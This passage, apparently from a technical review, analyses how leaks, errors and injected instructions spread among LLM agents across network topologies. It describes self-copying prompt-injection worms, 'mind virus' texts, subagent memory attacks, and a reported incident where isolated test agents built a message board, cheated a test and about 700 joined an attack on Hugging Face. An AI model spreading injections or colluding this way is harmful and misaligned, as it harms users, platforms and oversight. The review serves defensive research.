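With six agents on Llama, the average leak rate was 25 percent in the complete graph, 23 percent in the star, 17 percent in the ring, 15 percent in the tree and 13 percent in the chain. The rates on DeepSeek were lower, from 18 to 11 percent, but followed the same order. The order of the tree and chain is less certain, because the tree leaked less than the chain in three of the six combinations of model and group size. Liu and colleagues tested only a random third of the possible positions in the tree, so its average depends on which positions they drew.

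Grouping the six-agent Llama results by the distance between the two agents explains most of the ranking:

| Topology | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Complete graph | 25% | – | – | – | – |
| Star | 28% | 13% | – | – | – |
| Ring | 29% | 15% | 6% | – | – |
| Chain | 25% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The topologies leak at similar rates between agents the same distance apart. The complete graph leaks most overall because all its agents are neighbours. Its many indirect routes seem to add little, since neighbours in the complete graph leak no more than neighbours in the chain. If a single contact were enough to pass on details and each attempt were independent, the rate in the complete graph would be higher, because details could also travel through the other four agents.

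The averages also depend on how the positions are weighted. In the star, Liu and colleagues tested three cases and weighted them equally: the hub as target, the hub as attacker, and both roles on leaves. But ten of the fifteen possible pairs in a six-agent star consist of two leaves. Weighting every pair equally lowers the star's leak rate from 23 to 18 percent and raises the ring's from 17 to 19 percent, so the star no longer looks worse. The rates varied by several points between repeated runs, so the remaining one-point difference means little.

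Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, and by the fourth the rate had levelled off. Agents seem to settle early on what they will share, because the total would keep rising if each round gave every detail a fresh chance to leak. Dates, times and places leaked most, names leaked less, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked. This order was the same in every topology.

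The published version of *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure of leakage that also counts details a language model can infer from the attacking agent's final output. Leakage was again higher in denser graphs, over shorter distances and from more central targets.

In the chain, each additional hop roughly halved the leak, whereas in tests by Liang and colleagues, an instruction adapted to its route survived each hop about 95 percent of the time. At these rates, the leaked content would survive five hops about 3 percent of the time, and the instruction about 77 percent. The tests used different models and definitions of success, but the content also differed. Nothing required the agents in between to repeat a stranger's date of birth, while the attackers had written the instruction to be repeated. Putting more agents between a secret and an attacker can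 therefore protect the secret well but do little to stop an injection written for the route.

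## How errors spread when nobody attacks

A mistake can spread through an agent system without an attacker. Nobody has written it to survive being passed from one agent to another, so it spreads only as far as other agents accept it and use it in their own work.

### Errors, instructions and evidence

An injected instruction tells an agent to do something, and may also tell it to pass the instruction on. An honest error contains no instruction, but it can spread when other agents use it in their work. Suppose a research agent misreads a company's revenue, an analyst agent uses the figure to calculate a profit margin, and a writer agent recommends buying the shares based on that margin. The recommendation depends on the wrong revenue figure even if the writer agent never saw it.

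Independent evidence can correct an error. For example, a company's accounts can show that a revenue figure is wrong, whoever reported it. An injected instruction such as "forward this file" is neither true nor false, so the agent has to check whether the sender had the authority to give it. Attackers can also plant false claims, which enter the system the way injected instructions do. Agents adopt these claims as facts, so evidence can correct them too.

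The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the type of error. Xie and colleagues distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the task's reference data or a verified tool result, from faithfulness errors, which the material given to the agent doesn't support. A reviewer with the same documents can catch a faithfulness error by rereading them. If the documents are out of date, rereading them makes the error look correct, so the reviewer needs another source.

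Honest errors can also start anywhere and at any time, whereas an injection usually enters at one point. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, includes this in a model of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims that a model states fluently:

$$\mathbf{H}(t+1)=P\,\mathbf{H}(t)+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ lists each agent's share of hallucinated claims, $P$ describes how strongly agents take over each other's claims, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds new errors each round. If every row of $P$ adds up to $r$ and every agent makes new errors at a constant rate $e$, the hallucination rate settles where $h=rh+e$, so

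$$h=\frac{e}{1-r}.$$

If agents make new errors in 1 percent of claims, the error rate settles at 2 percent for $r=0.5$ and at 10 percent for $r=0.9$. Below the epidemic threshold, an injection planted once dies out, but honest errors persist because agents keep making them. These errors become common well before $r$ reaches 1.

### A reproduction number for hallucinations

Jamshidi also estimated a reproduction number, meant to be the average number of further hallucinations that one hallucination causes. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The last column below shows how much the number of hallucinations would have grown from the first round to the last if each of the four steps had multiplied it by the reproduction number.

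| Topology | Reproduction number | Hallucinated claims | Measured growth | Growth implied |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Ring | 0.86 | 9.1% | 1.18 times | 0.55 times |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 12.6% | 1.37 times | 1.63 times |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 13.9% | 1.45 times | 2.14 times |

These figures come from runs in which an adversary planted false claims or biased the component that verified them. In runs without an attack, the hallucination rate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 percent in all five rounds. This suggests that honest errors did not increase in this system, and the difference between 0.86 and 1.21 shouldn't be read as a finding about them.

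The reproduction number isn't a count of observed cases either. For each pair of agents, Jamshidi modelled the probability that agent $i$ adopts a claim from agent $j$ as

$$P_{ij}=\sigma\bigl(\beta_1c_j-\beta_2D_{ij}+\beta_3S_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $c_j$ is the sender's confidence in the claim, $D_{ij}$ is how much the two agents disagree, $S_{ij}$ is the structural influence of the link, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The reproduction number adds up all these probabilities and divides by the number of agents:

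$$R_0=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_jP_{ij}.$$

This formula may account for part of the ranking. A fully connected graph of six agents contains every link that a scale-free graph of six agents could have. If each link carried the same adoption probability, the fully connected graph would therefore have the higher reproduction number. The scale-free graph can only come out ahead if its links have higher probabilities, and the term for structural influence is one way they could get them. (With six agents, "scale-free" can mean little more than that one or two are better connected than the rest.)

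Averaging also hides the effect of hubs. In a six-agent star where every adoption probability is 0.5, the formula gives 0.83, which suggests that errors die out. But the spectral radius of the same matrix is 1.12, so errors grow in the linear model.

The reproduction numbers don't match the measured growth well. New errors could explain why hallucinations increased in the ring despite a value below 1, but not why they increased less than implied in the other two graphs. The value for runs without an attack also differs between tables, at 0.34 in one and 0.04 in another, and a single agent gets 0.34 even though it has no other agent to infect. The measured hallucination rates give some support for ranking the ring below the two denser or more centralised graphs, at least under attack. But the reproduction numbers are too unreliable for a designer to judge whether a system is above or below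 the threshold.

### Error amplification without contagion

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), looked at errors that nobody had planted. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked in parallel without exchanging messages, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator. In decentralised teams, the agents debated and all read each other's messages. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct messages between workers.

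The headline result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This sounds like a comparison of wrong answers, but it isn't one. Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor compares failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}},$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. The trace-level factor is meant to measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures between agents, and they estimated it from the tokens in execution logs. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The table sets them beside task-level factors calculated from the average success rates.

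| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Task-level factor |
| - | - | - | - |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent teams failed 18 percent more often than single agents, a real disadvantage but far less than a factor of 17. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, and among these averages only the one for independent teams falls within that range.

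It is unclear what 17.2 represents. Independent agents never message each other, and they had no coordination failures in the same study's classification of errors. They took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent. The trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on performance in a regression that included other measures of coordination (p = 0.66).

Independent teams have no edges between workers, so one worker's error can't spread to another, and their errors aren't an example of contagion. An error goes straight into the combined answer because nothing compares that worker's answer with the others. The communicating teams caught more errors. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1 percent in independent teams, 11.2 percent in decentralised ones and 8.3 percent in centralised ones. For contradictions, the rates were 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 percent. Extra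 channels also brought coordination failures, at a rate of 12.4 percent in hybrid teams but only 1.8 percent in centralised ones.

The communicating teams also solved more tasks than the independent ones, but only about as many as a single agent. That is probably because all the arrangements had the same total budget and coordination used part of it. The task mattered far more than the arrangement. Centralised teams had a task-level factor of 0.57 (43 percent fewer failures) in financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, and 1.66 (66 percent more failures) in a Minecraft crafting benchmark, where each step depended on the one before.

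Results from medical safety tests are similarly mixed. On the harmful medical prompts in *MedSentry* (2025), a team of agents modelled on MetaGPT scored 1 to 8 points higher on four safety measures than a single agent told to think before acting. On an older set of prompts, the team did worse on three of the four. Because these scores rate only the final answers, they are weak evidence about how errors spread between agents.

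### One faulty agent in three structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced errors deliberately to study how teams of agents handle known mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, they either rewrote an agent's profile so that it made subtle mistakes or edited its messages directly, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The errors contained no instructions for other agents to repeat them. The researchers tested six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

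| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Final agent | Performance drop |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | coder | tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | CAMEL, SPP | assistant or programmer | user or assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | debater or solver | judge or critic | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. (The conclusion of the paper gives larger drops for the hierarchies, of 12.1 and 9.2 percent, which may be left over from an earlier version.)

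Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In MAD, for example, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so when one debater was faulty, the other still produced a competing answer. In the linear systems, the faulty coder was the only agent writing code, and the tester had nothing to compare it with. A supervisor that gives each worker a different part of the job would also be a hierarchy, but wouldn't have this advantage.

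The mix of tasks may also have widened the gap. Both hierarchical systems worked on all four tasks, while one linear and one flat system only wrote code. Programming, where one wrong line can break a program, was the most vulnerable task. Its average drop was 22.6 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for translation, which a slightly wrong word rarely ruins.

Some injected errors helped. In one CAMEL conversation, an obvious bug led the other agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an existing bug. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in each message from 40 to 60 percent, three of the six systems did better because the errors had become too obvious to miss. A single-contact contagion model cannot account for this, because it assumes a corrupted message either does harm or has no effect.

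### When a reviewer catches an error

When two workers disagree, a reviewer knows that there may be a mistake, but the second answer helps only if the reviewer can tell which one is right. Suppose two workers each make a mistake 20 percent of the time, independently. Both are wrong in 4 percent of cases, and exactly one is wrong in 32 percent. A reviewer that picks at random when they disagree is wrong 20 percent of the time, no better than a single worker. If it picks the right answer in three out of four disagreements, it is wrong 12 percent of the time.

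External tools can catch some errors. The Self-collaboration system ran its code through a compiler, and syntax errors had little effect on it. In most of the systems, code that ran but did the wrong thing was more damaging. Agents were also easily reassured, which makes a review unreliable when the reviewer reads a colleague's description of the work instead of testing it. Huang and colleagues describe a faulty program that agents recognised as wrong until someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. With the comment, all six systems could accept the program.

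Errors from agents higher in the hierarchy are particularly hard to catch. A reviewer that checks work against a faulty specification will pass the error on. In CAMEL, where the user agent gives instructions and the assistant carries them out, a faulty user agent reduced the programming score to 25.3, compared with 29.3 for a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager reduced it to 22.0 and a faulty coder to 26.8. These differences are modest, but they are consistent with a result from Xie and colleagues, who placed an outdated notice in an agent's standing instructions and found that it got past reviewers in several frameworks.

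Telling agents they may object can greatly reduce the damage from a faulty agent without changing the graph. With a faulty coder, Self-collaboration's programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3. When Huang and colleagues added a line to each agent's profile allowing it to challenge what others sent, the score rose to 70.7. Adding a separate inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 74.4, and using both raised it to 75.0. These gains are larger than the differences between the three structures, and they suggest that the agents could often recognise the mistake but didn't correct it unless their role called for it.

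However, the verifier itself can cause the problem. In Jamshidi's experiments, biasing the verifier did more damage than corrupting one or two of the six agents. With a biased verifier, adoption of false claims rose from 16.7 percent in the first round to at least 18.1 percent in the second, whereas it fell when the attacker corrupted agents instead. An attacker introduced this bias, but a verifier that relies on an outdated source would also approve the same false claim every time it came up.

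Making the reviewer more capable may help less than improving the workers. Kim and colleagues compared web research teams that had a strong orchestrator and weak workers with teams that had a weak orchestrator and strong workers. The teams with strong workers solved more tasks in all three model families, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points, which is a small difference on a benchmark of 100 tasks. An orchestrator that can reject poor answers still can't choose a good one if no worker has found it.

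### Why late correction costs more

A reviewer may recognise an error only after other agents have built on it. Xie and colleagues call the resulting resistance to correction "consensus inertia". They intervened at different steps of a workflow and counted polluted rounds, a measure of how much erroneous context had accumulated by then. The count was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

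Delaying the intervention can't lower this count, because it is a running total that stops when the intervention begins. It measures how much a correction has to undo, not whether the correction works. The count rose more from step 2 to step 4 than from step 4 to step 6, so there is no sign here that the backlog accelerates.

There are still good reasons to expect late correction to take more work. One of them is that later work may build on the error. If a specification names the wrong software library and a reviewer notices at once, only the specification needs to change. Several steps later, the code, tests and documentation may all depend on that library, so an agent that corrects only one of them would make it inconsistent with the rest.

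The other reason is that the correction has to persuade agents. Suppose an agent changes its mind once 30 percent of the relevant messages support the correction. If it has read one wrong message, a single correction makes up half of the messages, and the agent accepts it. If it has read four, the correction makes up only a fifth, and the agent keeps the error. A failed test or an original document should have a better chance of changing the agent's mind than another agent's opinion, because its weight doesn't depend on how many messages agree with it.

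More discussion doesn't necessarily help agents solve the problem. In CAMEL, conversations that ended in a failed program averaged 9.8 rounds without injected errors and 11.6 rounds with them.

How quickly the damage from an uncaught error grows depends on the topology. In a seven-agent chain where each agent reads only its predecessor, an error by the first agent can affect one more output with each step. In a full mesh, it can affect all six other agents in the next round, so catching it one round late can be as damaging as catching it six steps late in the chain. Checking each output before other agents read it would avoid most of this damage, but an early reviewer has less information. For example, a wrong assumption in a specification may become visible only when somebody runs the code.

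## Shared memory, files and message boards as hidden connections

Two agents that never exchange messages may still share a folder, a task list or a database of past emails. If one agent writes to it and the other reads from it, the communication graph has an edge between them, even if the designer never drew one. Such edges can connect many agents that appear isolated.

### Seven agents and one file

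If seven agents have no message channels, their adjacency matrix contains only zeros, so ρ is 0 and an injection into one agent can't reach the others. If all seven then read and write one file, and the file is counted as a node, the graph is a star with the file at the center and the agents as its seven leaves. Its ρ is √7, or 2.65, slightly higher than for a supervisor with six workers.

Unlike a supervisor, a file can't reject what an agent writes, and it keeps the text until somebody removes it. Let $\beta_w$ be the chance per round that a corrupted agent writes the injected content into the file, and $\beta_r$ the chance that a clean agent adopts it from there. Agents drop the content at rate $\delta_{\text{agent}}$, and cleaning removes it from the file at rate $\delta_{\text{file}}$. A small infection then grows when

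$$7\,\beta_w\beta_r>\delta_{\text{agent}}\,\delta_{\text{file}}.$$

Suppose both β values are 0.05 and agents have a 20 percent chance of dropping the content each round. If the file also has a 20 percent chance of losing it each round, the infection dies out. To prevent growth, cleaning must have at least an 8.75 percent chance of removing the content from the file each round, or about once every 11 rounds.

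If nobody ever cleans the file, it acts like a hub that never forgets, and the infection persists however quickly the agents recover. The file exposes every clean agent again in each round, so the share of corrupted agents settles at

$$\frac{\beta_r}{\beta_r+\delta_{\text{agent}}},$$

which is 20 percent at these rates. Restarting all seven agents clears them only until they next read the file.

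The graph depends on each agent's permissions. Only an agent that can both read and write the file creates a loop, so if $m$ agents can do both, ρ is √m. If three agents can only write and the other four can only read, ρ is 0, but an injection into one writer can still reach all four readers. Reachability is then the more useful measure, as it is for pipelines.

The layout of the file also matters when agents weigh a claim against other evidence. An unsigned summary may be a reader's only source, and then a threshold offers no protection. If the file instead lists a signed entry from each of the seven agents, one corrupted entry is a seventh of what the reader sees.

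### Messages and files together

Most systems have message channels as well as shared stores. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with people who meet at home and at work, and they model each kind of contact as a separate layer over the same population. With message edges $A_1$ and file-sharing edges $A_2$, each with its own transmission probability, a small infection grows when

$$\rho(\beta_1A_1+\beta_2A_2)>\delta.$$

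Rozan, Simoy and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*, derived the reproduction number for an infection that spreads on two layers. In a single random network it is

$$R=\frac{\beta}{\delta}\,\frac{\langle k^2\rangle-\langle k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle},$$

where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts and $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the average of its square, which is large if there are hubs. Writing $b=\beta/\delta$ for each layer, the combined reproduction number is the larger eigenvalue of

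$$J=\begin{pmatrix}R_1&b_2(\langle k_1\rangle-1)\\b_1(\langle k_2\rangle-1)&R_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every agent has about the same number of contacts, the combined reproduction number is close to $R_1+R_2$. Two layers in which an infection would die out separately can therefore sustain it together. For example, suppose every agent has six message contacts and six file contacts, and $b$ is 0.14 in both layers. Each layer has a reproduction number of 0.7, and the two together have 1.4. Separate tests of the messages and the files would both suggest that the system was safe.

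Hubs can make the combined reproduction number lower than the sum of the layers' numbers. Suppose that in each layer, 90 percent of agents have two contacts and 10 percent have twelve. Each layer's reproduction number is again 0.7, but the combined number is only 0.98, just below the threshold, because Rozan and colleagues assume that the layers are independent, so a hub for messages usually has few file contacts. If the same agents are hubs in both layers, the same method gives 1.4 again. A supervisor that also maintains the shared plan would be a hub in both layers.

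In Rozan and colleagues' simulations of individual people, the simple sum matched the number of infections that early cases caused, so it is a reasonable first estimate. In their model, recovered people are permanently immune, but an agent can adopt the same content again the next time it opens the file.

### Injections that copy themselves into emails and files

The best-known early example of spread through stored text is Morris II, a worm described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). The researchers built it to attack applications that use retrieval-augmented generation. Such an application searches a store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Schneier, in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, relays the researchers' account of a test with email assistants running on GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. An attacker's email entered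 one assistant's database. When a user's question caused the software to retrieve that email, the model followed the injected instruction and produced a reply containing private data. The reply went into the recipient's database, where it could infect the next assistant.

The assistants had separate databases and never addressed one another. Their users' correspondence connected them, so a diagram of any one assistant would not have shown the connections.

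A stored email does nothing until the software retrieves it, which lowers the chance of infection per query. But the email stays in the database, where later queries can still retrieve it. If a database holds 1,000 emails and each query retrieves ten, an email that is no more relevant than the others has a 1 percent chance of being retrieved per query and a 63 percent chance of being retrieved at least once in 100 queries. A test that asks a few questions right after the injection is planted could easily miss it.

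More recent models have also copied injections. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes how OpenAI's automated attacker looked for text that made an agent both carry out the attacker's task and repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. In one example, an agent answering an email included the injected message in its reply. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. A third agent followed a series of Slack messages, sent messages of its own and reposted the injection.

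According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found these attacks in June, during adversarial training of GPT-5.6. The agents that copied the injection into emails and files ran on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the one in the Slack test ran on GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of its attacker's goals in the training of future models.

All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no sign of such attacks in real incidents. Cross also notes that in the examples a single agent reproduces the injection, and no second agent reads the copy and repeats it. In the shared-file model, the examples show that $\beta_w$ can be above zero, but they don't provide an estimate of $\beta_r$. The emailed reply would start an epidemic only if the recipient's agent opened it, followed the instruction and copied it again.

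### Ideas that survive a context wipe

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of agents in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They created theirs by having a language model write many variants of a text and keeping the ones that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One started out corrupted and could only send messages, while the others could also read and write shared files. At the end, a model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the planted ideology. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign ideologies, such as concern for whales,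 spread more widely.

The researchers also compared two versions of the network. In the fully connected version, the corrupted agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second version, mostly because it failed to spread beyond the first recipient. This is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it seems, because the researchers had selected the texts in the fully connected version, where the corrupted agent did much of the spreading itself. A text could do well there without being good at getting other agents to pass it on.

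The second experiment used texts selected over two hops. Agents, each with its own private files, met in pairs and exchanged messages. The software wiped their conversation history after every meeting, so without the files the recovery rate δ would have been 1. An agent's own file is in effect an edge from that agent to itself in the next session.

The type of file made a large difference. The software inserted one file, which agents could edit, into the system prompt at the start of every session. Agents had to open any other files themselves. The table gives results for texts that told agents to carry out an action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting a user's files:

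| Where the carrier kept the text | Next agent infected | Carrier didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't adopt it |
| - | - | - | - |
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| System-prompt file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from carriers that never passed the text on. When a carrier did pass it on, the next agent became infected 71 percent of the time if the carrier kept the text in the system-prompt file and 55 percent if it kept the text elsewhere. When they started their next session, agents that had saved the text in an ordinary file often missed or dismissed the instruction to spread it.

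If each meeting infects a new agent with probability $p$, an infection grows when each carrier meets, on average, more than $1/p$ uninfected agents. This threshold is about two agents when the carrier stores the text in its system-prompt file and about six when it stores the text elsewhere. Because 88 percent of infected agents used the system-prompt file, the infection rate stayed roughly constant from one hop to the next after a small initial drop.

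The ideological texts were less stable because agents tended to restate them in their own words. One text about American dominance turned into a statement about depending on a common type of computer system. Agents kept passing it on at about the same rate even though the ideology was gone, so a count of infected agents would have overstated how far the attacker's goal had spread.

Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action texts and warned the other agent instead, even when the researchers had put one of the texts in its system-prompt file. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and did not pass the text on.

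### A public feed

A post on a social network for agents can have thousands of readers, but in one experiment injected instructions spread less easily through posts than through direct messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a network that had connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak, and tried to create texts that would spread through its posts. The method that had worked for direct messages failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted text. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's reposts didn't infect others. The researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only after adding a conventional computer virus that altered the agent's files directly.

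Researchers who examined activity on the real Moltbook found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

The star model leaves out dilution, which limits the danger of a large feed. Suppose $m$ agents each publish one post per round and each agent reads 20 posts. The average post then has 20 readers, whether $m$ is 100 or 100,000. Adding agents raises the number of readers a post could have, but not the average. If every agent instead reads a shared file in full, the number of readers per entry grows with the number of agents.

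### What a new subagent starts with

Copying memory into a new agent also creates an edge. When an agent starts a subagent to handle part of a job, the software may give it some or all of the parent's memory. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes full inheritance, partial inheritance (the parent selects what to pass on) and no inheritance. Under full inheritance, a planted instruction can be in the subagent's memory before the subagent receives any messages.

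If agents inherit instructions only from their parents, the network is a tree in which every edge runs from parent to child. Like a one-way pipeline, the tree has no loops, so its spectral radius ρ is 0, but it can keep growing. If every agent starts $c$ subagents and each adopts an inherited instruction with probability $q$, the expected number of corrupted agents in generation $g$ is $(cq)^g$. With three subagents per parent and $q = 0.9$, the expected number in the fourth generation is about 53. A spectral radius calculated from a diagram of the agents running now would not reflect this growth.

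A subagent often exists for only one task, but its parent collects results from many subagents. A corrupted result can enter the parent's memory, and the parent can pass it to subagents it creates later. One subagent can therefore infect another through the parent, even if the two never run at the same time.

Cai and colleagues found four weaknesses in OpenClaw's standard configuration:

- Subagents could inherit memory without restriction.
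- Subagents had access to resources beyond those their role required.
- A subagent's copy of the memory could become outdated after it started.
- A subagent could terminate a sibling, which creates a dependency link between them.

Outdated copies can complicate recovery, because a subagent that inherited a false instruction may keep following it after an operator removes it from the parent. Giving a subagent more access than it needs can also add edges to the network. For example, a subagent that should only search the web might be able to write to a file that other agents read.

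Cai and colleagues demonstrated all four weaknesses with working attacks and confirmed them on models from five other vendors. They attribute the weaknesses to the software that manages the agents rather than to any one model. The attacks show that the routes exist, but a designer would still need to measure how often an ordinary subagent adopts and repeats what it inherits.

### A message board among isolated agents

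The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents shows how far the actual communication graph can differ from the intended one. The agents found each other and chose to cooperate, without any prompt injection.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents obtained software packages from a shared store that did not separate its users' activity. Some noticed traces of the others and began using the store as a message board. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

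On the intended graph, ρ was 0. If all 1,200 agents had read and written one common board, the graph would have been a star with a ρ of about 35. This figure is rough because not every agent read everything and some also used other boards.

One agent also became a hub on the board. It sent about 10 percent of all work assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed parts of that work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. Nobody had appointed this agent as a supervisor, so a diagram that included the board but showed all its users alike would still not have shown the hub.

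About 700 agents eventually joined a collective attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the board during one period, more than 90 percent joined. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

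The 90 percent figure isn't an estimate of β because it covers only agents that were already on the board, many of which had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. It also can't distinguish single-contact contagion from threshold adoption, because an agent arriving at the height of the attack could see many others taking part.

Some of the agents ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, but its resistance to injected instructions offered little protection because the agents were acting on goals they already had. The board also connected agents that had started at different times. Agents from the further batches OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found a board that others had been writing on since 8 July.

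## Why experiments rank the same topologies differently

Star, chain and densely connected topologies each rank as the riskiest in some experiments and the safest in others. One paper found such a reversal with a single model and a single kind of attacker, so differences in models and attackers do not fully explain the disagreement.

### One study, opposite rankings

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a 2026 ICML paper, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues tested whether agent systems would carry out harmful requests. They adapted three benchmarks written for single agents: BrowserART (100 harmful browser tasks, such as sending a phishing email), RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code) and OS-Harm (44 harmful desktop tasks). Their 13 configurations were a single agent, six stars that divided the work differently, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh with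 more memory. They ran six models on the browser test, three on the desktop test and two on the coding test.

In this experiment, a malicious user directly asks the agents to do something harmful. There are no injected instructions or corrupted agents, so nothing has to spread, and the main defence is for an agent to refuse. The results show how much the ranking of topologies can change while the threat stays the same, but not how well a topology contains an injection.

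This is the share of harmful tasks that each system completed, with four specialist agents in every topology:

| Test | Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Browser | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Browser | Qwen3-VL | 9.0% | 37.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| Browser | Llama 70B | 27.0% | 35.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% |
| Browser | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
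| Browser | GPT-5-mini | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Desktop | GPT-4o | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Desktop | GPT-5-mini | 4.5% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Desktop | GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 6.8% | 11.4% | 6.8% |

With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest of the three topologies in the browser test and the least risky in the coding and desktop tests. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. In the coding test, the star completed 28 harmful tasks and the mesh 33, and in the desktop test the star completed four and the chain seven. The scoring also adds noise, because a language model judged the runs and the researchers disagreed with 7 percent of its verdicts when they spot-checked a tenth of the logs they had not yet reviewed. But the star was the riskiest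 in the browser test, and the chain in the coding test, by margins too large to dismiss.

GPT-5.4 refused nearly every harmful task in the browser and coding tests, so the topologies hardly differed there. It refused less reliably on desktop tasks, where the differences in harmful completions may partly reflect how well each topology completes tasks in general. The single agent and the chain completed 42 and 40 percent of ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 28 percent for the mesh and 22 percent for the star, and they also completed more of the harmful ones.

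With GPT-4o in the browser, the mesh was safer than the star because it refused 78 percent of the harmful requests at the planning stage, while the star refused 45 percent. The mesh's lower completion rate on ordinary tasks, 81 percent compared with the star's 98 percent, does not explain the result. Letting the mesh agents share their memory raised ordinary completion to 98 percent, but harmful completion only rose from 7 to 8 percent.

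### Rankings across the literature

*MESA* (2026) studies another kind of threat, the corruption of a single message channel. In a customer-service system, these attacks succeeded about 35 percent of the time in a chain and 10 percent in a mesh, averaged over channels, tasks and models. The table lists this result with the other comparisons of topologies under attack or with planted errors.

| Study | Threat | Measure | Safest | Riskiest |
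| - | - | - | - | - |
| Hagag and colleagues, browser, GPT-4o | malicious user | harmful task completed | mesh | star |
| Hagag and colleagues, coding, GPT-4o | malicious user | harmful task completed | star | chain |
| Hagag and colleagues, desktop, GPT-4o | malicious user | harmful task completed | star | chain |
| *MESA*, customer service | one corrupted channel | success per channel | mesh | chain |
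| *Corrupting Ties* | replaced answers | changed decisions | fully connected, mesh | chain, cycle |
| Liang and colleagues | injection adapted to the graph | target agent obeys | mesh | star |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | one attacking agent | attack success | star, attacker at a leaf | star, attacker at the hub |
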